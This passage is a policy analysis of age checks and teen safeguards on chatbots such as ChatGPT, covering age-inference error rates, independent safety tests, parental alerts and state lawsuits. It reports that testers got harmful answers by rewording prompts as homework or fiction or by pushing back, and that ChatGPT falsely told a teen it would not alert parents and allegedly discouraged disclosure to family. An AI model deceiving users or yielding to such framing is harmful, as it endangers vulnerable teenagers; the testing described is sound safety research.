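OpenAI postponed the launch twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, describes several causes. Engineers found it hard to train a model to produce explicit conversation without also producing illegal scenarios. Some investors expected little profit from the feature and saw a large risk to the company's reputation, which the errors in age inference made look worse. OpenAI said it would first research the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) confirmed that there was still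 no launch date in September, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests from adults.

A minor who passes as an adult on ChatGPT therefore gains less than one who gets into Pornhub. An adult mode would have made each missed minor a more serious error without changing the age model's accuracy. It would also have weakened the case for inferring age instead of verifying it. The Commission expects verification for pornography, and although its guidelines do not bind a search engine such as ChatGPT, OpenAI would have found it awkward to argue that inference is enough for written erotica.

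### Leaked error rates and an independent test

None of the six companies appears to publish an error rate for its age inference. The best available figure is a leaked one from the Journal's report, which says OpenAI's system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, according to Engadget, so the system would have counted about 12 million of them as adults. Engadget's suggestion that millions of minors would have accessed erotic chats is too strong, because many of the 12 million would never have asked for one.

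The Next Web gives a looser figure of about 10%, which it describes as one in ten users. That would be a different measure, because most users are adults, but it may be a rounded version of the same leak. OpenAI told the Journal that its model performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

The 12% is hard to judge without knowing how many adults the system wrongly restricted at the time. A model that put everybody in the teen version would miss no minors. It also matters whether OpenAI counted minors who gave their true date of birth. If 70% of teenagers did so and the model caught 60% of the rest, it would miss 12% of all teenagers but 40% of those who lied, who are the ones it is meant to identify.

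In the only detailed independent test, ChatGPT never moved accounts registered to adults to its teen version, even though the testers posed as young teenagers. The test was part of the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), which covers more than 4,000 prompts. Fowler (2026) describes it in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts that suggested a young teenager, mentioning starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts still counted as adult.

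This is a bad result for OpenAI, but it doesn't show how often the model misses minors, because the model classifies accounts rather than single messages, and the 1,000 prompts came from a limited number of accounts. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on patterns over time. The testers may also have looked like adults in other ways, such as by writing during office hours, when a real 13-year-old would be at school.

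Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the leak. If the system missed 12% of accounts like these, it would miss both of two independent accounts only about 1.4% of the time. The 12% figure probably applies to a different population, such as teenagers with long histories or honest birth dates. The result also conflicts with OpenAI's policy of choosing the teen version when in doubt, since there seems to be clear reason for doubt when an account's owner claims to be an adult at sign-up and 13 in conversation.

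Fowler wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or require stronger checks before granting access. The institute accepts money from the technology industry, including companies whose products it tests, but says it keeps full control over its results.

### Choosing between missed minors and restricted adults

As with face scans, a stricter setting for age inference catches more minors but also restricts more adults. Assume a chatbot with 10 million users, of whom 10% are minors, and two possible settings:

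| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors caught | 90% | 98% |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 5% | 15% |
| Minors missed | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Adults restricted | 450,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Adults as a share of flagged accounts | 33% | 58% |

The stricter setting protects 80,000 more minors and restricts 900,000 more adults, or about 11 adults for each additional minor. That ratio may be acceptable if the adult version offers explicit role-play and the teen version withholds little that most adults want, but it probably isn't if the company closes flagged accounts.

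The model's precision also depends on the share of users who are minors. If only 2% of the 10 million were minors, the looser setting would flag 180,000 minors and 490,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the people it restricted would be adults. The same model would be fairly precise on an app popular in schools, but much less so on a professional tool.

Appeals change the totals. Suppose that 60% of wrongly flagged adults verify their age, and that half of the flagged minors appeal and 5% of those succeed, perhaps with a sibling's face. At the looser setting, 180,000 adults remain restricted and another 22,500 minors get the adult version, bringing the total to 122,500 minors. At the stricter setting, 540,000 adults remain restricted, and the 24,500 minors who get through on appeal outnumber the 20,000 the model missed. Beyond some point, a company that wants to protect more minors should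 improve the selfie check rather than adjust the inference model.

An average catch rate also hides differences by age. Suppose the million minors are spread evenly from 13 to 17 and the looser setting catches them at these rates:

| Age | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 99% | 2,000 |
| 14 | 97% | 6,000 |
| 15 | 94% | 12,000 |
| 16 | 88% | 24,000 |
| 17 | 72% | 56,000 |

The overall rate is still 90%, but more than half of the missed minors are within a year of adulthood. Many parents would accept this system more readily than one that missed 10% at every age. A useful error report would break the figures down by age and count users who lied about their birth date separately. The institute's test, in which testers posed as 13-year-olds, gives some reason to doubt that real systems do as well with the youngest users as this example assumes.

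### Long histories and no history

If any service can infer a user's age from their activity, a chatbot should be able to, because a year of conversations can include details about school timetables, friends and exams. A porn site has little information about a first-time visitor beyond the page requested and the time of day.

Privacy loss increases as age estimates become more accurate. The conversations that reveal a user's age may also concern an illness, a pregnancy or trouble at home. OpenAI already stores these conversations to run the service, so it may not need to collect more for the age model, but it is using adults' conversations as well as minors' for a new purpose.

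OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT without logging in. It cannot tell how old these users are, because without an account there is no history to examine, so it gives them the more protective version. This safeguard requires no data, and an adult who wants help with a letter will hardly notice it. A porn site cannot do the same, because it has no harmless version to offer someone who declines to prove their age.

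A visitor who enters 1990 as their year of birth when registering may get the adult version, while one who enters nothing gets the protective version, even though the date is almost no proof of age. OpenAI could close this gap by keeping each new account in the protective version until it had enough history to estimate the user's age or the user had verified it. In its European blueprint, the company asks lawmakers to require a protective default whenever a provider "cannot determine with sufficient confidence" whether a user is under 18. Read strictly, that requirement would cover most new accounts.

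Minors can also easily exploit a delay in detection. If the model needs two weeks of use to recognise a teenager, one who opens a new account every fortnight will never be in the teen version. Each new account loses the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, which matters little to someone who wants answers but much more to someone attached to a companion.

The age checks used on adult sites would technically work on chatbots too. A chatbot provider can request proof of age from the EU's app at login, as a video site can, and save the result to the user's account. OpenAI would rather infer a user's age first and, where possible, rely on the operating system or app store to establish it. That is close to what Aylo wants for adult sites.

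### Which kinds of evasion carry over

Premise 4 has much less evidence behind it than the debate suggests. For most of the routes that minors take around checks on adult sites, nobody has published figures on chatbot users:

| Route | Evidence from adult sites and other services | Evidence from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| False date of birth | Most common method among British children, across all services | Test accounts registered to adults kept the adult version for a week |
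| VPN | Between 14 and 30 of every 100 hours of American adults' viewing | None published |
| Someone else's ID or account | About 3% of British children had used a relative's ID | None published |
| Another service | 37% of British children had chosen a service because it had no age check | None published |
| Open-weight model at home | No close equivalent | None published |

The British figures cover online services in general, so they may include some chatbots, but the survey did not report them separately.

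A VPN should be less useful on ChatGPT than on Pornhub, because connecting through Canada should not change an account's teen status. It might still help where ChatGPT's age checks differ by country. While age inference was running in the United States but not in the EU, an American teenager might have avoided it by appearing to be in Germany. An Italian might use a VPN to get a selfie check without the document. Both examples assume that OpenAI determines a user's country from the internet connection, which is a guess. Users will have more reason to try this if national laws diverge further.

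Borrowed accounts are probably a bigger problem for chatbots than for adult sites. Few parents share a Pornhub login with their children, but many families have one tablet on which ChatGPT stays logged in, so a child can use a parent's account without trying to evade the age check. The model then has to classify an account with questions about both mortgages and fractions. If it classifies the account as an adult's, the child gets the adult version. If it classifies the account as a minor's, the parent has to send Persona a selfie, after which ChatGPT stops inferring the user's age and the child has the adult version permanently.

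### Moving to another chatbot

The warning in a Tech Policy Press essay that minors could move to offshore chatbots was conjecture, but alternatives do exist. The essay describes a growing market of pornographic chatbots and mentions that Grok already offered what critics called a "porn companion".

How many minors would leave ChatGPT probably depends on how much its restrictions take away. An age check on a porn site blocks minors from the whole site, but teenagers can still use ChatGPT for Teens for homework, stories and advice, so most have little reason to look elsewhere. Those who leave would tend to be the ones who wanted romantic or sexual role-play, and they would turn to services with fewer safeguards. Few minors might therefore leave, but they could include the ones the restrictions were most meant to protect.

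Character.AI is a better test because it took its main product away from under-18s. After complaints from regulators, safety experts and parents, it limited them to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then reduced the limit to zero by 25 November 2025. These users had often spent a long time with particular characters. That attachment might make them less willing to move to another service, because they would lose the character, or more determined to rebuild it there.

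No published study appears to have followed the minors Character.AI restricted. Because the limit fell gradually, a study could have tested whether they were moving to rival companion apps. If they were, use of those apps should have risen with each cut, and risen more in the evenings and at weekends than during school hours. Download figures alone could not show this, since adults also left services that began asking for their age, and a teenager may install five apps and keep none. Researchers would need a panel of minors whose parents had agreed to tracking, of the kind Ofcom used for pornography, with chatbots included. Character.AI could also report how many of the restricted accounts later passed as adults, which would show how many minors who seemed to have left had stayed by giving a new birth date.

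### Models without a provider

Adult sites have no close equivalent to running an open-weight model at home, since even a mirror site has an operator whom a regulator can try to block. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2025.

Running an open-weight model yourself is still fairly demanding. The user has to find a suitable model, install the software and own a computer that can run it at a tolerable speed, while many children use a phone or a school laptop. Installation is getting easier, so this obstacle may not last. For now, a 14-year-old is more likely to encounter an open-weight model on a small company's website, which presents it as a character and checks age only by asking the user to click.

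## Blocking entry versus limiting what a chatbot says

An age check is a form of access control, which restricts who may enter a service or use a feature. A chatbot provider can also use output control, which restricts what the chatbot will say to a given user. ChatGPT for Teens relies mostly on output control. A 14-year-old can use it, but it should refuse some requests that it would fulfill for an adult.

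Premise 5 is that blocking minors from entering a site protects them. This is close to true for a pornography site, because nearly everything on it is pornography. A check that turns a minor away prevents the harm without denying them anything that parents or lawmakers want them to have.

Most of what teenagers do with a general chatbot is harmless or useful, so they would lose a lot if an age check blocked them. The harm comes from particular answers, or from how a relationship with the chatbot develops over weeks, and it can affect anyone who passes the check. How much an age check helps depends on whether the concern is sexual content or self-harm.

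### Sexual content

Access control works best when a provider keeps explicit material in a separate feature. With its shelved adult mode, for example, OpenAI could have checked the ages of only those users who turned the feature on.

The British government plans to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, according to the law firm CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). Other chatbots could stay open to teenagers but would have to verify that a user is over 18 before enabling sexually explicit features. Critics object that the plan misses general companion apps, where users create their own characters and intimacy develops from there.

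Role-play is hard to put behind an age check because it can turn sexual at any point. A user might begin an adventure story with a knight, reach a kiss after 40 messages and something explicit after 80, without ever switching on a feature. The provider could demand proof of age at message 41, but only if its software detected that the story had changed. An age check in the middle of a conversation therefore depends on the same software as limiting what the chatbot says.

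An age check also cannot fix a bad rule about what a chatbot may say to minors. Tech Policy Press cites a 2025 Reuters investigation that found Meta's internal policies permitted its chatbot to have "sensual" conversations with minors. Even if Meta had known every user's exact age, those policies would have allowed the same conversations.

In the tests behind the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT refused every prompt that asked for sexual or romantic role-play on teenagers' accounts, both before and after the teen version launched. It did worse when testers wrote as if they were already in a relationship with it. When asked whether it was cheating on the user, it answered as a partner would. That answer breaks OpenAI's own rule against romantic language with minors, but it is very different from showing a child pornography, and the concern it raises is more about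 emotional dependence.

### Self-harm

Age checks are a poor way to prevent self-harm, partly because a chatbot that explains how to hurt oneself is also dangerous to adults, so even a perfect check would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Blocking entry could also make things worse for some minors. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice. If a chatbot turns away a 14-year-old who is thinking about suicide, it may end the only conversation they were willing to have. Some would talk to a parent or call a hotline instead, and others would tell nobody. None of the tests described here measures how many would do each.

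Limiting what a chatbot says can cause the same problem if it rules out the whole subject. In September 2025, Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teenagers, and would direct teenagers to expert resources instead, as DRG News (2025) reported. A referral is better than a harmful answer, but a link to a hotline offers little to a teenager who has already decided not to call.

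Clinical guidance suggests a more demanding standard, which a chatbot could meet in roughly these steps:

1. Recognise the risk, including when the user only hints at it.
2. Ask about immediate danger: what the user intends, whether they have the means, whether they are already hurt and who is nearby.
3. Withhold any detail that would make the harm easier, even if the user presents the request as fiction or homework.
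4. Offer crisis support and help the user find an adult they trust, bearing in mind that a parent may be part of the problem.
5. If the danger is serious, alert a parent or another person who can act.

Recognising a risk does little to improve a chatbot's reply unless the chatbot also plans how to respond. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine chatbots wrote down before replying to a simulated teenager. When the reasoning did not mention the risk, 66% of the replies failed the relevant clinical criterion. When it mentioned the risk but did not include a plan for everything the criterion required, 58% failed. When it mentioned the risk and included a plan for every required step, 14% failed. The gap is large, though the last group may include easier cases.

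### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT can notify a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's. The alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violence and, since September 2026, eating disorders. OpenAI aims to send them within an hour.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested parental alerts on more than a dozen new linked accounts. Testers posing as teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in explicit terms for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI objected that much of this testing happened before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute replied that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI specified. It didn't publish separate results for those accounts, but no account triggered an alert, so OpenAI's objection explains only part of the result.

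Alerts worked somewhat better on accounts with a longer history. On one, testers sent 251 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis response, and the parent received two alerts. The institute infers that alerts depend on how much sensitive conversation has built up, not on how serious a single message is.

OpenAI would have a reason to wait for more evidence before alerting parents, because serious crises are so rare that even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 2,000 of them are in serious danger in a given week. A system that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others sends 1,800 correct alerts and 4,990 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alerts are false. If the system waits for more evidence, it might catch only 60% and wrongly flag 0.05%. About 71% of its alerts are then correct, but it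 misses 800 teenagers in danger instead of 200. Teenagers disclosing a crisis for the first time are the most likely to be missed.

A more basic objection is that alerts may stop teenagers from saying anything. Mock and colleagues note that adolescents often fear that confiding in a health provider will lead to a call to their parents. Some have good reason to fear this. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have put her in more danger. Hiding the alerts would not solve the problem. ChatGPT told one tester using a linked account registered to a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, although notifications were on. A teenager who discovered this was untrue would probably not confide in it again.

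OpenAI limits what it shares with parents, which protects the teenager's privacy but can make an alert hard to use. The alerts testers received did not include when the conversation took place. Teenagers can also unlink their account from a parent's at any time.

A provider could address some of this by letting teenagers name another adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor. It could also send serious cases to a trained reviewer who decides whom to contact, though a stranger would then read the conversation. Faster alerts are possible. The institute reports that mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a first explicit disclosure, although these apps have far fewer conversations to monitor than ChatGPT.

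### Tests on teenagers' accounts

The earliest widely cited figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). In 2025 its researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, each with 20 prepared prompts on self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse (Vilcarino, 2025, *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*). CCDH's report, *Fake friend*, classed 638 of 1,200 ChatGPT responses (53%) as harmful. These responses came through the developer interface, which has no teenage accounts, so the 53% doesn't reflect the protections of a minor's account.

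CCDH tested ChatGPT again in November 2026, using four accounts registered to 13-year-olds in Ireland, the UK, the US and Canada. Of 120 initial prompts, 41% received a harmful answer, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). The researchers then reworded the prompts that had received safe answers, for example by presenting them as homework or fiction. This raised the total to 82%, which means roughly 49 of the 71 prompts first answered safely went on to receive harmful answers. The higher figure shows what a persistent teenager can obtain, but not how often an ordinary one receives harmful advice.

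The researchers also linked each account to a parent's account. The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent received one, and the other two parents received none. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm. Four accounts are too few to show that ChatGPT treats countries differently.

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran tests at about the same time, and its results look much more favourable to OpenAI. ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating. The results differ partly because CCDH counted an answer as harmful if it contained enabling information, even alongside warnings and a crisis number. CCDH also kept rewording prompts until they worked. Both groups chose their own prompts, and neither set is a sample of what teenagers ask.

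The institute was more critical of how ChatGPT responded to teenagers in trouble. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named professional or a general medical service. Testers ran them on 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the teen version launched:

| Share of ChatGPT's responses | Before launch | After launch |
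|---|---|---|
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Contained a question | Nearly all | 13% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six responses and could be chance. The fall in questions is too large to be chance, and it matters because a chatbot that doesn't ask whether someone is already hurt cannot judge how urgent the situation is. On suicide and self-harm prompts alone, ChatGPT gave a resource 88% of the time in both rounds. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the rounds, so the teen version may not have caused the differences.

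OpenAI told Fried that its own, much larger dataset shows that ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to under-18s over the same period. Both this and the institute's finding could be true. If more teenagers raised the subject, ChatGPT could display more hotlines in total while offering them in a smaller share of the conversations that needed one. OpenAI would have to publish that share to settle the question. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI is among the institute's funders, which makes the institute's harsh rating somewhat more credible.

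Companion chatbots have done far worse than general ones. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 companions and 10 general assistants with three scenarios each, in which a teenager raised suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. Two paediatricians, who did not know which chatbot had written each response, rated 83% of the general assistants' responses as appropriate but only 22% of the companions'. The general assistants referred the teenager to a specific resource in 73% of conversations, compared with 11% for the companions.

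The same study offers some evidence against premise 5. Nine of the 15 companions had a minimum age of 18, compared with four of the ten general assistants, so the group with stricter entry rules gave much worse answers. Those rules were weak, since only nine of the 25 chatbots had any age check, and the researchers counted entering a date of birth as one. But a provider that officially has no teenage users has less reason to prepare for them.

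All of these tests used invented teenagers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of the research, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, with a higher share among younger respondents. The figure depends on what respondents considered encouragement and does not measure how many came to harm, but it is too high to dismiss the problem as something only testers can provoke.

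### Whether safeguards weaken over long conversations

Chatbots have become better at responding to explicit statements such as "I want to die". They still do less well with hints and with the conversation that follows their first answer.

Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* describes how Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in late 2025, using teenagers' accounts with parental controls where possible. *Teens Are Turning to AI for Support* reports that the chatbots responded well to single explicit messages but often lost track of the danger over several turns. In one conversation, a teenager mentioned scars from self-harm, and the chatbot recommended products for covering them at swim practice. Meta objected that the test predated important safety updates (Education Week, 2025).

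SAFE-Teen, the study by Mock and colleagues, is better suited to finding the cause. Twelve clinicians helped design it, and software simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. At a chosen point, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply, so that only the teenager's behaviour differed. When the teenager pushed back against a limit, the failure rate rose by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse and by 11.8 points on diagnosing mental illness.

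Safeguards therefore weaken at least partly because users pressure the chatbot, not just because a conversation is long. But Northeastern Global News reports that Northeastern University researchers found the safeguards in most models now withstand repeated attempts to get around them on suicide and self-harm, though not on subjects such as disordered eating and substance use.

Twenty exchanges take perhaps half an hour, which is much too short to show how a teenager comes to depend on a chatbot. OpenAI's main safeguard against very long use is a reminder to take a break. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts to the teen version of ChatGPT and saw two reminders, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they kept opening new chats, so a teenager who talks to ChatGPT all evening in several short conversations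 may never see one.

### The state lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. The states also allege that ChatGPT coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they had told the chatbot.

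OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It added that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards. Fortune notes that all the incidents may have happened before the teen version launched in August. The states respond that the current version is not clearly less dangerous.

The states still have to prove these allegations. They sued under consumer protection law over what ChatGPT tells people and how OpenAI describes its safety, and many of the alleged victims are adults. A stricter age check would therefore address only a small part of their complaint. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), so a victory could change ChatGPT's answers for everyone.

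### Does a chatbot need to know the user's age?

If the harm comes from a chatbot's answers, the provider could make those answers safe for everyone and stop asking about age. Nobody would have to scan their face or let software estimate their age from their conversations. A child would gain nothing by entering a false birth date or using a parent's tablet, because there would be no adult version to reach. On self-harm, answers that are safe for children are close to what adults should receive anyway.

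A good model can also be safer without information about a user's age than a worse model with it. In SAFE-Teen, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14% of the clinical criteria when it had no information about age. All 18 chatbots failed an average of 24.9% even after the researchers told them the user was a teenager.

The objection to a single standard is that one strict enough for a 13-year-old would treat every adult as a child. A novelist may want a love scene or a violent one, a nurse may need to know which doses are dangerous, and a lonely 50-year-old may enjoy a companion that remembers yesterday's conversation. A provider can offer these things to adults and withhold them from minors only if it can tell the two apart. It also can't alert a parent unless it knows that the user has one who should be told.

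SAFE-Teen seems to support this reply. The researchers ran the conversations both with and without a set of instructions stating that the user was 13 to 17 and telling the chatbot how to behave:

| Type of failure | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing a romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
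| Missing or mishandling indirect suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding inadequately to self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |
| All 22 criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

The failure rates look worse than what a single user would experience. The researchers counted a failure if it occurred in any version of a scenario, and many failures were omissions, such as not asking a question. They also tested the chatbots without the extra filters and alerts of a consumer product.

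These results have a more serious weakness as an argument for age checks. The instructions combined the user's age with orders to avoid romantic role-play, discourage dependence and refuse harmful requests. Those orders might have worked just as well without the age, and researchers would have to run the same conversations with the orders alone to find out. Until they do, the improvement supports stricter rules for teenagers, but it does not show that including the user's age improves the model's responses.

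Providers use age information to decide when to apply the stricter rules, and its value depends on how much the chatbot's adult and teenage versions differ in their answers. Suppose 10% of minors pass as adults and the table's rates hold. For romantic and sexual boundaries, the average failure rate for minors is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 26%, or 7.1%. A perfect age check would lower it to 5%. For indirect suicide risk, the rate is 52% however good the check is, because both versions fail equally often. To reduce that rate, the provider would have to improve the model.

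The argument for age checks is therefore strong for a chatbot that offers erotica to adults, but weak for one that refuses it to everyone, as ChatGPT mostly does now. For self-harm, the argument applies mainly to parental alerts.

A provider could also act on what a user says without deciding how old the account holder is. The institute's testers kept the adult version of ChatGPT even after writing that they were 13. OpenAI told Fried that its age inference can take up to two weeks, longer than the seven-day test, and that it adds some weaker protections in the meantime. But OpenAI doesn't have to wait for that inference. ChatGPT could apply the teenage rules to any conversation in which the user claims to be 13, with very little loss to an adult who was joking.

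### One user under three designs

Nora, a hypothetical 15-year-old in Dublin, asks a chatbot for help with algebra on Monday. On Wednesday she writes a fantasy story with it that turns romantic. Late on Friday she tells it that her family would be better off without her.

| | Adults only | A teenage version | One safe standard for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | No help | Help | Help |
| Romantic story | Not available | Continues without the romance | Continues without the romance, for adults too |
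| Friday's message | No reply | Crisis support, and perhaps an alert to a linked parent | Crisis support, but no alert to a parent |
| If Nora passes as 18 | Adult answers | Adult answers | The same safe answers |
| Her neighbour, aged 40 | Must prove his age | May have to prove his age | Never has to, but cannot write a love scene |

The adults-only design treats the chatbot like a pornography site. It prevents the romantic story, but Nora also loses help with algebra, and nobody sees Friday's message unless she tells someone else. She might instead send it to another chatbot. CMS reports that after Character.AI barred minors, smaller developers set up services to attract them and advertised on social media. Such services are generally far less safe.

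A teenage version serves her best if the provider knows she is 15 and the chatbot interprets her messages correctly. But she may have entered a false birth date, and chatbots in SAFE-Teen missed or mishandled indirect hints like Friday's message about half the time. She may also switch to a less restricted chatbot, though more likely over Wednesday's story than over Monday's algebra.

If the chatbot applies one safe standard to every user, Nora's birth date makes no difference. But it would also refuse to write some scenes for her neighbour, and he may move to a less careful provider himself. Nora's parents would never receive an alert, either.

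A provider can use different designs for different risks. It could handle self-harm with the same care for every user, reserve explicit material for people who have proved they are adults, and use a teenager's stated age to limit romance and offer parental alerts. Nora might still get around the limit on her story by claiming to be 18. If she did, she would receive the same crisis support on Friday night as any other user, but her parents would not be alerted.
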